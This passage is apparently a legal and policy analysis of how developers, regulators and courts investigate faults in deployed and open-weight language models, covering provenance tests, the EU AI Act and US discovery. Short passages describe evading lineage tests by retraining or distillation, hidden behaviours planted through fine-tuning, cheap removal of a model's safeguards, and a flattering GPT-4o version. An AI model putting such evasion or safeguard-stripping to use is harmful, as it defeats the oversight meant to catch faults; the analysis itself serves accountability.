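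In April 2024, a group of Microsoft researchers tried to withdraw WizardLM-2, a family of language models they had released under the Apache 2.0 licence. They took the weights down within about a day of release, explaining that they had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing required by the company's release process. By then other people had the files. As the licence allowed, some posted copies on Hugging Face, and several inference companies, which run models for paying customers, began offering the largest version.

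A removal therefore mainly affects people who haven't downloaded the model yet and software that downloads the file again each time it starts. A bank with the file on its own servers might not notice. Similarly, some users will never install a corrected version.

Hosting sites also have trouble finding the copies they would want to remove. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. A renamed copy looks like any other upload. Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models at once as an open technical problem. A thorough test would also have to cover what each model does after further fine-tuning, which multiplies the work.

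Inference companies are in a better position to help. A company that runs the faulty model can stop serving it to every customer at once, and it probably has their email addresses and may have some logs. A permissive licence usually doesn't let the developer force the company to do this, but the company has its own reasons to drop a model that is harming its customers. None of this would affect our bank, which runs its own copy.

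Users can volunteer evidence, which is unusually easy to check when the weights are open. If a hospital finds a prompt that triggers a fault in the base model, it can remove the patient details and publish the prompt, and anyone with the same weights can try it. But the hospital has to notice the fault first and be willing to admit to it.

### How far one group of models has spread

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China began investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The two Republican chairs published their report on 20 November. According to the report, these models are already widely used across the American economy, and much of that use is "hard to track".

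Airbnb, the short-term rental company, told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If one of Airbnb's models went wrong, Alibaba would have no sales contract to rely on and probably no telemetry.

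The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, but this became public only after an outside developer recognised the base model. Cursor's technical report now names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Before the developer's discovery, a customer who found a fault in Composer 2 would not have known that Moonshot AI might need to hear about it.

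The chairs compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs think AI models will be harder to remove, because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Smalley (2026) reports their warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

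The companies' evidence is more mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most other uses almost at once (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Anysphere told the committees only that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models. Three companies are too few to show what is typical, and the chairs were arguing for a policy. Still, the evidence suggests that finding the models may often be harder than replacing them.

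One of the chairs' proposals would help with that whatever country a model comes from. They want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. A bank that bought a ready-made savings adviser would then know which developer's warnings to look out for. (The chairs would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive uses in critical infrastructure, which is a separate question from investigating faults.)

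The House Homeland Security Committee also reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and treats this as a sign of growing dependence. But the requirement could make faults easier to investigate, because a developer that negotiates with its largest users learns who they are and could ask them to keep logs and report faults.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

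Until products come with such a list, investigators may have to identify the base model themselves. A hash won't help if someone has fine-tuned the model. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a test for what a fine-tuned model's weights still have in common with those of its base model.

A language model processes text through a stack of similar blocks. Within each block, one table of weights, W_in, transforms the incoming signal, and another, W_out, turns the result into a correction that the block adds to that signal. The investigator multiplies the two tables:

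M = W_out × W_in

Training tends to produce a similar pattern along the diagonal of M in every model of this design, related or not. The investigator therefore subtracts it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder, R, depends on the model's training. The investigator scales every R to the same length, pairs the blocks of the two models, and measures how closely the two Rs in each pair point in the same direction. The score is the average of these measurements, which is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

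This method also works when someone has disguised a stolen model by shuffling its internal units, which is a common trick. The shuffling doesn't change the model's answers, but a plain comparison of the weights then shows very little resemblance. It cancels out when W_out multiplies W_in, so the score stays the same.

Thakur and Khoury first tried the test on small models they had trained themselves, so they knew which models descended from which. Every descendant scored at least 0.855, and every unrelated model scored at most 0.004. They then compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with ten public models of the same shape.

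| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | True relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuned descendant | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Fine-tuned descendant | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Descendant with extensive further training | 0.336 |
| Seven others | Independently trained | Below 0.001 |

Heavy modification weakened the signal for CodeLlama, but its score of 0.336 is still far above those of the unrelated models. In another experiment with small models, deleting 85% of the weights lowered the score to 0.58, while one unrelated model reached 0.20. Training a small model to hide its origin worked better as a way to evade detection. It could bring the score down to the detection threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance, and reliably below it with a 12% loss. A company determined to conceal its model's origin might accept that loss.

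The threshold is the highest score of any known unrelated model. There are only seven such models for Llama-2, so the formal guarantee limits the chance of a false match only to one in eight. The actual gap between the scores is much more convincing, but a lawyer for the accused company would certainly bring up the weak guarantee.

A match also doesn't show which model came first, so investigators need release dates as well. The test can also miss distilled models, which developers train to imitate an existing model's answers. These models scored about 0.002 because they share no weights with the original, but they may well have learned some of its faults.

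The biggest obstacle in a dispute is that the investigator needs both sets of weights. If the bank won't hand over its model, the developer could try a test that only requires putting questions to it. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model doesn't. They pick 40 of these, put each to the suspect model with the answers in four different orders, and count how often it makes the same mistake. Shared unusual errors suggest that two models are related, much as they suggest copying in an exam. In one illustration, a related model matched the original on 39 questions and an unrelated one on 10.

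Zhang and colleagues tested this on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. With the threshold set to allow at most 1% false alarms, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs. That is accurate enough to support a suspicion about one bank, but much less useful for a search. If a developer checked 10,000 models on a hosting site and 100 of them descended from its own, it would find about 88 of those and wrongly flag about 99 others. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the only basis for an accusation, and they didn't test models that someone had altered to evade detection. A bank's savings-advice model might also refuse to answer chemistry questions, which the test would count as a mismatch.

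Tests of behaviour can also mislead by making separately trained models look more closely related than models that share a base. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the words that models were inclined to produce in response to 250 factual prompts. Models trained separately on identical data had a similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. Correcting for differences in vocabulary nearly closed the gap but didn't reverse it. An investigator would do better to use questions to find a suspect model and then ask for its weights to confirm the suspicion.

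A developer could make all this easier by planting a watermark, a hidden and recognisable signal, in the weights before release. Casper and colleagues report that designers still struggle to make watermarks both hard to remove and hard to notice. The UK AI Security Institute thinks people can get round current tracing methods with some effort, but that the methods could still be useful, like fingerprints in a criminal case. It expects the main barrier to be getting hosting sites to build these methods in.

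### The case for openness

Publishing the weights takes power away from the developer, but it lets anyone investigate the base model without asking permission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology didn't need the agreement of Zhipu, a Chinese developer under US export restrictions, to assess its latest model, which it rated the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. The release of DeepSeek's R1 similarly let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Clarke and colleagues could run their experiments on hidden triggers because Qwen3-8B was free to download and fine-tune.

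More investigators can also run more tests. A developer who asks 30,000 test questions would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If ten independent groups each ask 30,000 different questions, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them sees it. This assumes the groups' questions are as realistic as a customer's, and that whoever sees the strange answer recognises it as a fault.

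The other advantage is that nobody can take a downloaded model away from the people studying it, or quietly replace it during an investigation. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, outsiders could no longer test it. However, nobody can withdraw a dangerous version of a downloaded model either. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

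Outsiders also lack some of the developer's evidence. Özcan and colleagues point out that many "open" releases include the weights but not the training data. Like the Department of War's testers, independent researchers may therefore find a fault without learning how it got there.

### If the bank had downloaded its model

Suppose the bank had downloaded its base model under the Apache 2.0 licence instead of buying a commercial one. It fine-tunes the model on its client meetings as before, and in March the model starts steering savers towards the expensive product. A newspaper reports the complaints in June, but the bank has never said which model it uses.

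The developer may not realise that the story concerns it. If the bank's adviser is open to the public and will answer general questions, the developer could try a test like *Stemma* and find that the model is probably a descendant of its own. It could then ask the bank for logs, but it would have no right to audit the bank and no paid licence that it could threaten to revoke.

If the fault is in the base model, public weights would let outsiders do most of the investigation without the developer. A consumer group or a university could download the same weights and test them with invented clients to look for the steering. Once someone published a conversation that reproduced it, the bank could privately check the result against its own logs. The bank could also hire any specialist it liked to examine the base weights, and the developer couldn't refuse or delay the examination or ask to approve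 the findings.

If the fault came from the fine-tuning, those outsiders would all test the base model and find nothing wrong. Their results would give other customers less reason to worry about their own copies. But the altered weights, the client records and the logs would still be inside the bank, which could refuse the university as easily as it refused the developer. Such a fault is plausible. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change.

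The bank's fixed copy has a similar limit. The bank can check its base file against the published hash and be confident that it is using the same base weights as in March, which is an advantage over a hosted model that the developer may have updated since. But a fine-tuned version advised the savers, and if the bank retrained that version in May without keeping the old one, the public download can't bring it back.

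The developer could publish its own test results and ask the bank to run a comparison, and the bank might agree if it wanted help. European law may give the bank duties of its own if it has changed the model enough. If the bank still refused, the developer would have no contractual way to get the evidence, and somebody would need a legal power that doesn't depend on the licence.

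## What can European law require, and of whom?

The European Union's AI Act can apply to a customer whether it bought its model or downloaded it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 Act in July 2026. The amended Act requires some customers to report problems to the developer, and it lets public authorities inspect both of them. No article lets a developer enter a customer's premises, read its logs or copy its model.

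The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the bank's base model, and for AI systems, which combine a model with an interface and the other components that make it usable. A system's "provider" is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and then sells it or starts using it under its own name. A bank that builds an adviser around a licensed base model is therefore probably both the adviser's provider and its deployer, and the model's developer is only a supplier. The duty to investigate a faulty system falls on the system's provider, which in this case is probably the bank.

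### When a bank's model counts as high-risk

Most of the relevant duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, and AI that prices life or health insurance. Recommending savings products is not on the list, so the bank's adviser would count as high-risk only if it also did something that is, such as assessing whether a client could afford a loan.

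The Act places no obligations on AI systems outside its listed categories, according to the European Commission, and an early estimate put these at 85% of all AI systems. The bank's adviser would fall just outside this group, because the Act requires that a chatbot's users know they are talking to an AI. But the Act would not require the bank to keep logs, suspend the adviser or tell the developer about the steering.

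The Act also bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, whatever the system's risk class. A model that singled out confused elderly savers for a poor product might break that rule, but one that recommended the same product to everyone probably wouldn't.

### A duty to investigate, but no right to enter

Now suppose the developer sells the bank a finished credit adviser, which makes the developer its provider. The adviser starts rejecting women who have the same income and debts as men it accepts. This is probably a "serious incident", because the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The definition also covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.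 The savers' losses would be a harder case, because the bank could dispute that a poor return is "serious harm to property".

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, or within ten days if someone has died and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. On one reading, if a bank deploying the model tells nobody about an incident for two weeks, the developer has one day left to report it.

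After reporting, the provider must "without delay, perform the necessary investigations", assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This rule sensibly guards against hasty repairs, but it binds only the provider, so a customer could correct its document store within the hour without breaking it.

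The developer needs evidence from the bank to carry out this duty, but the Act does much less to ensure that the developer gets it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, including data "which may be provided by deployers". Under this wording, customers can send data but don't have to. Before July 2026, the Commission was due to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. The guidance could suggest what data customers should send but couldn't require them to send it.

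The customer's own duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The table shows what each would give the developer.

| What the customer must do | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| Monitor the system as its instructions describe, and inform the provider "where relevant" | Whatever the customer considers relevant |
| Warn the provider or distributor, and the authority, if normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and suspend use | A warning |
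| Tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, before telling the authority | Early notice, but not necessarily any logs |
| Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | Nothing directly, although the evidence survives |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Nothing |

Six months is long enough to be useful. If a fault began in March and the first complaint arrived in June, the bank would still have the March logs. However, the article covers only logs the system generates automatically, and does not require them to contain whole conversations. Data-protection law may also require the bank to delete some logs sooner.

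A bank satisfies the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, and it keeps the logs as part of the records that the same law requires. The exemption mentions only monitoring, so a bank apparently still has to report risks and serious incidents.

If the customer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the customer instead. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that a provider would count as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. That limit comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), not from the Act. The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, and the final version may differ, so a bank that builds its procedures around the 24-hour limit may have to revise them.

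A developer probably cannot rely on its legal duty to investigate as a right to whatever access the investigation needs, because the Act grants access expressly where its drafters wanted it, for instance to authorities that need training data. Lawmakers also revisited the neighbouring articles in July 2026 and left both the duty to investigate and the customer's duties unchanged. If the bank refuses to share its logs, the developer would have to investigate with the evidence it has, record the refusal and tell the authority that the bank holds the rest.

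The developer's better option is to use the instructions for use, which it writes and which Article 26 requires the customer to follow. It could instruct customers to log full conversations, keep old versions of the model and run a set of test questions every month. A customer that ignored these instructions could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most licence contracts put far less at stake. But the Act defines instructions as information about a system's intended purpose and proper use, so an instruction to hand over client files on request would probably fall outside the definition.

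### When fine-tuning makes the customer responsible

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer takes over the provider's duties, including the duty to investigate, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that used a general chatbot to decide who gets a loan would meet the last condition.

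Fine-tuning is a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in its original conformity assessment, the check it makes before putting the system on the market. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter its purpose. A developer that expects its customers to fine-tune a credit adviser on their own loan records could include this in the assessment. It would then remain the provider, and would still have to investigate when a fine-tuned copy went wrong.

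If the bank becomes the provider, the developer stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the bank. Under the July amendments, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving "targeted technical access" for testing. The amendments also allow authorities to fine a company that doesn't comply. The Act therefore gives this right of technical access to the customer, not the developer. The developer can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

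A similar rule applies when the bank builds its own credit adviser on someone else's base model. The bank and the developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the bank needs to comply with the Act. The Act exempts suppliers of many free and open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The rule is awkward for open-weight models because a bank may have downloaded one without ever contacting its developer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act assigns. The two companies can also agree that the bank will send logs back to the developer, but the Act doesn't require this.

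The Commission judges whether the bank also becomes responsible for the model itself mainly by how much computing power its fine-tuning uses. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a customer becomes the provider of the modified model if its fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token of text. Suppose the base model has 70 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

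6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose the bank fine-tunes the model on records of 100,000 client meetings, each 5,000 tokens long, and goes through them three times. That makes 1.5 billion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁹) = 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations

The bank is below the threshold by a factor of more than 3,000 and would need records of about 333 million meetings to reach it in the same way.

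If a customer can't find out how much computing power the developer used, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The bank's fine-tuning takes about a fiftieth of the lower threshold. Almost no ordinary customer will exceed these thresholds, and one that did would be responsible only for its own modification.

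The threshold is a poor guide to who caused a fault. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a modest amount of fine-tuning gave a small model a hidden behaviour. A bank could therefore cause a fault entirely through its own fine-tuning and still not count as the provider of the model, although it might count as the provider of the system.

### What the authorities can demand

National market surveillance authorities enforce EU product law, including most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems. Their basic powers come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which was written for products such as toys and machinery and applies to "economic operators". The European Commission's *Article 74* extends that term to everyone the AI Act covers, including deployers, so the powers appear to reach a customer that only uses an AI system.

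| Power under Article 14(4) of the 2019 regulation | What it could produce at the bank |
|---|---|
| Require documents, data and technical information, and copy them | Logs, settings and version history |
| Require access to embedded software | The software around the model |
| Inspect without notice, and enter business premises | The servers, and whatever the bank failed to mention |
| Obtain samples and reverse-engineer them | Arguably, a copy of the fine-tuned model |
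| Order corrective action, or a withdrawal or recall | A repaired adviser, or none |

Neither law explicitly mentions model weights. An authority could probably obtain them as technical data or as a sample of the product, but a bank could dispute this in court.

A bank that has become the provider of a high-risk system can be required to disclose more. Providers must give the authority full access to the data sets they used to develop the system, which would include the bank's client-meeting records. The authority may also see the source code if it needs to, but only after tests and documents have proved insufficient.

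For a high-risk system that a bank uses in its financial services, the authority is normally the bank's own financial supervisor. The supervisor already knows the bank and handles confidential client records, but it may know much less about language models. If it can't finish its work without information about the underlying general-purpose model, the European Commission's *Article 75* lets it ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office must then obtain the information and pass on what is relevant within 30 days. A supervisor that used both routes could compare the bank's logs with the developer's training records, which neither company can do alone.

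An authority must use these powers proportionately, and national law may require it to get a court's approval first. Before making an order, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. It can inspect only to check compliance with the law, which is an obstacle in the original savings case. If the adviser isn't high-risk and tells clients it is an AI, poor advice alone probably breaks no rule in the Act. The supervisor would do better to use its powers under financial services law, which let it examine how a bank advises its clients, whatever technology the bank uses.

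According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the developer's compliance when the documents are not enough to establish it. It can request access through an interface or ask for the source code, but the request goes to the model's provider. In the bank's case, the request would give the AI Office the base model, which the developer could already test on its own.

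The new Article 75a gives the AI Office stronger powers over some complete systems. Its officials may enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them. They may also order a company to explain its AI system, give access to it and retain all the data needed for an investigation. A company that resists can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, that is up to €500,000 a day.

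A developer would want a retention order in the first hours after an anomaly, before the bank retrains its model, but the AI Office can't issue one to an unrelated customer. Article 75 limits these powers to systems built into very large online platforms or search engines, and to systems whose provider, or its corporate group, also developed the underlying model. Even for those systems, the Office can use them against a deployer only if it is the provider or belongs to the same group. According to the preamble, other deployers should remain under national supervision. The 2019 regulation doesn't expressly allow national authorities to order retention, but they can arrive unannounced and take copies.

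### Can an authority give the developer what it finds?

No article requires an authority to share a customer's evidence with the developer, and several discourage it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* obliges authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. According to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, they must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Information the AI Office collects under Article 75a may be used only for the purposes of the Act.

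None of this bans sharing completely. Finding and repairing a fault in a high-risk system is arguably one of the Act's purposes, so an authority could argue for sharing what the repair requires. The bank could also consent. Without its consent, an authority that passed on raw client conversations or fine-tuned weights would take a serious legal risk.

Sharing conclusions is much safer. A supervisor could tell the developer that the base model rejects women when an application mentions part-time work, and supply an invented application that triggers the fault. The developer could then reproduce the fault without seeing a real client's file. Article 78 also leaves authorities free to issue warnings, and the 2019 regulation requires them to publish information that they consider relevant to protecting users.

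The developer may learn more if it becomes a suspect. An order against a company must state its exact grounds. If the AI Office proposes to find that a company has broken the Act, the company may see the case file on negotiated terms, except for confidential information and the authorities' internal documents. The developer would have to face such a proposed finding to get this access, and the file might still leave out the bank's logs.

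The AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors to help with the inspection, but they must be independent, which seems to exclude the developer's own engineers.

A recall under the AI Act might return the altered model to its developer. The Act defines the recall of a system as a measure to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. Disabling the model would also count as a recall, and a bank that wanted to protect its fine-tuning would prefer that. If the bank had become the provider, even an order to return the model would not get it to the developer.

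### Military and police systems

The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whoever uses the system, so a private contractor's system can qualify. If a ministry used one system for both intelligence work and processing visa applications, the Act could cover the visa work because the system would not be used only for national security.

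Police forces remain within the Act, but they may keep "sensitive operational data" from the developer. This is data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes that could jeopardise criminal proceedings if disclosed. The exclusion covers both the data a provider collects for monitoring and a deployer's reports of risks and incidents. If a high-risk police model began to misidentify suspects, the developer might learn that something had gone wrong without seeing any of the cases. The police would still have to keep the logs and cooperate with the market surveillance authority, which for such systems is usually the data-protection authority.

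### Which duties apply now

The July amendments delayed most of the rules on high-risk systems, but not the authorities' powers.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality (Article 78) | 2 August 2025 |
| Authorities' powers (Articles 74, 75a and 92) | 2 August 2026 |
| Monitoring and incident investigation (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Duties of customers, and of those who modify systems (Articles 25 and 26), for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
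| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the amendments postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. But both cover only high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part. The most sensible reading is that the duties are formally in force but cover almost no systems until December 2027. No court has confirmed that reading, so a cautious developer might still prepare to report incidents now.

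If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the postponed rules start, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. The relevant date is that of the first unit, so a developer could keep selling an unchanged credit adviser from 2027 for years. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) It is unclear whether another round of fine-tuning is a significant change. A bank that wanted to avoid the new duties would have a reason to argue that it isn't, or to stop updating a model that needed updates.

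The bank in the original example has its problem in 2026, when no customer duty under Article 26 would apply yet, even if its adviser had been assessing loans.

### A refusal in 2028

A later incident shows how the rules would work together. Suppose the developer first puts its finished credit adviser on the market in January 2028, and the bank uses it unchanged. On Monday 6 March, the bank discovers that the adviser has been rejecting women unfairly. It suspends the adviser, tells the developer and then tells its financial supervisor, as the law requires. The bank refuses to share any logs.

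The developer must report by 21 March. Because it made both the model and the system, it reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office passes the report to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based, which may not be the bank's country. Meanwhile, the developer tests its own copy with invented applicants and finds nothing.

The AI Office can inspect the developer but not the bank. It can ask a national authority to inspect the bank on its behalf, or the bank's supervisor can act on its own initiative. If the supervisor proposes an order on 22 March and the matter isn't urgent, the bank has until at least 5 April to respond, a month after it discovered the problem. The bank must keep its logs for now under the six-month rule, but Article 26 doesn't require it to keep a copy of its document store as it was on 6 March.

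The supervisor reads the logs and finds that the rejected women had all mentioned maternity leave. It could tell the developer this and ask it to test for the pattern. The developer would then have what it needed, but only because the supervisor recognised the pattern and chose to pass it on.

### Evidence in a product liability case

Someone harmed by the model may be able to get evidence through a lawsuit. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. It holds manufacturers responsible for damage caused by defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so it would not cover the bank's existing model.

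The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the bank's savers would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against mis-selling. A better example is a hospital that runs a customer-held model to suggest drug doses. A patient is injured by a wrong dose and sues the model's developer.

Under Article 9 of the Directive, the patient must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can restrict who sees them. If the developer fails to disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

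A developer that needs evidence to defend itself can make a similar request, but only to the patient. The hospital is not a party to the lawsuit, and the Directive doesn't require outsiders to disclose anything. The developer also can't disclose logs it has never held. It would have to request them from the hospital under national rules of procedure. Some countries let a court order an outsider to produce documents, and others allow this only narrowly.

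The developer may get to see some of the hospital's logs if the patient sues the hospital too. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer under the Directive. A hospital that had heavily fine-tuned the model could therefore become a defendant and have to disclose its logs to the patient. The developer, as the other defendant, would normally see the evidence used against either of them, subject to any confidentiality order. It might therefore encourage the patient to add the hospital to the case, although this is unlikely to make the hospital more cooperative.

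The draft AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have gone further. It would have let courts order the user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence even when the user wasn't a defendant, provided the claimant had first tried to get it from the defendant. The draft gave this right to people seeking compensation, so a developer that only wanted to find a fault could not have used it.

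## What can American courts and agencies order?

American courts already have a power much like the one the withdrawn European draft would have created. In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other and from outsiders through a process called discovery. Both developers and injured people can use it. But someone has to sue first, and a model can keep malfunctioning for months during the legal dispute.

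Suppose, then, that the bank is an American national bank, and that it has again refused to help.

### What a lawsuit can reach

Three of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure could get evidence out of the bank.

| Rule | What it allows | Main obstacle for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 34 | Copying, testing or sampling another party's records, and entering its premises to inspect or test what is there | The bank must be a party to the lawsuit |
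| Rule 45 | A subpoena demanding similar evidence from an outsider | Somebody must already have sued, and the bank can object within 14 days |
| Rule 27 | Preserving testimony, and sometimes other evidence, before a lawsuit | The developer must expect a lawsuit that it can't yet bring |

Rule 34 is broad enough to cover logs, settings and fine-tuned weights, and probably test questions put to the model on the bank's own server. To use it against the bank, the developer needs a legal claim, such as breach of a promise to cooperate, and wanting to investigate a fault is not enough. If the savers sue both companies, the developer can use Rule 34 without bringing its own claim.

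Courts are reluctant to let one party search the other's computers. The committee that added electronic records to Rule 34 in 2006 warned that the change did not create a routine right of direct access. In *In re Ford Motor Co.* (2003), a woman who said her seat-belt buckle had come undone in a crash asked to search Ford's databases, and the trial judge allowed it. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order, partly because the judge had not found that Ford had failed to hand over required information. A developer would normally have to let the bank do the searching, and would get more direct access only if it could show that the bank had searched badly.

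If the savers sue only the developer, the bank is not a party to the case, so the developer needs a Rule 45 subpoena. If the bank objects, the developer has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the judge must protect the bank from significant expense. The judge may also cancel a subpoena that would reveal trade secrets, and the bank would certainly argue that its fine-tuning is a trade secret.

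Rule 27 lets a developer seek evidence before anyone has sued, but only if it shows that it expects to be a party to a federal case and can't start that case itself. A developer that could already sue the bank for breach of contract therefore fails, while one that expects savers to sue it may pass. In *Martin v. Reynolds Metals* (1961), the Ninth Circuit let an aluminium company inspect its neighbours' cattle because it expected them to sue over fluoride pollution. That is fairly close to a developer asking to inspect a model before its users sue. But judges generally refuse petitioners who want to find out whether they have a case. The developer must also give the other side at least 21 days' notice of the hearing.

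Requests must also be proportionate. A judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the evidence is worth the burden of producing it. The bank holds nearly all the evidence here, which favours the developer. A request for the 50 bad conversations and a set of replays should succeed easily, but a request for every client conversation since launch probably wouldn't. It is hard to predict whether a judge would order the bank to hand over a copy of the model's weights. The judge might reasonably wait until the replays had failed to identify the cause.

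The judge can attach a protective order, which limits who sees the evidence and how they may use it. These orders often let only lawyers and outside experts see the evidence, and often restrict its use to that lawsuit. The second limit is a serious problem for a safety investigation, because if the developer's expert finds that the base model was at fault, the developer might be forbidden to use that finding to repair other customers' copies. The developer should ask at the start for a term that permits repairs and warnings.

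### How long it takes

If the developer sues the bank and delivers the court papers on Wednesday 10 June, the bank has until 1 July to respond. Ordinarily the judge must set a schedule by about 30 August, and the two sides must meet to plan discovery at least three weeks earlier, by about 9 August. The bank usually has 30 days from that meeting to answer formal requests, so the developer could expect its first reply around 8 September, and that reply may consist of objections. Under the illustrative contract clause, the developer would have had the results of 50 replays by 17 June.

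A judge can speed this up for good reason, and can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing from the bank. Such an order might forbid the bank to delete its logs. The developer would still need a legal claim and proof that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which the owner of the cake recipes failed to prove.

The duty to preserve evidence starts much earlier, as soon as a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. The company must then take reasonable steps to keep relevant records, so a stern letter from the developer in June may be enough to oblige the bank to stop deleting them. If the bank still lets irreplaceable electronic records disappear, the judge can order measures to make up for the loss. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to assume that the missing logs were unfavourable to the bank, require proof that the bank meant to deprive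 the developer of them. A bank that carelessly retrained its model in May, before anyone had complained, would probably face no penalty.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The largest test so far of compelled access to AI records is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers and authors followed. The plaintiffs wanted OpenAI's logs to see what ChatGPT had been telling its users. In the bank's case the developer is seeking the records rather than holding them, but the arguments would be much the same.

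| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to keep logs it would normally delete |
| 26 September 2025 | The duty to keep new logs ends |
| November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds that order |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders a further 88 million |
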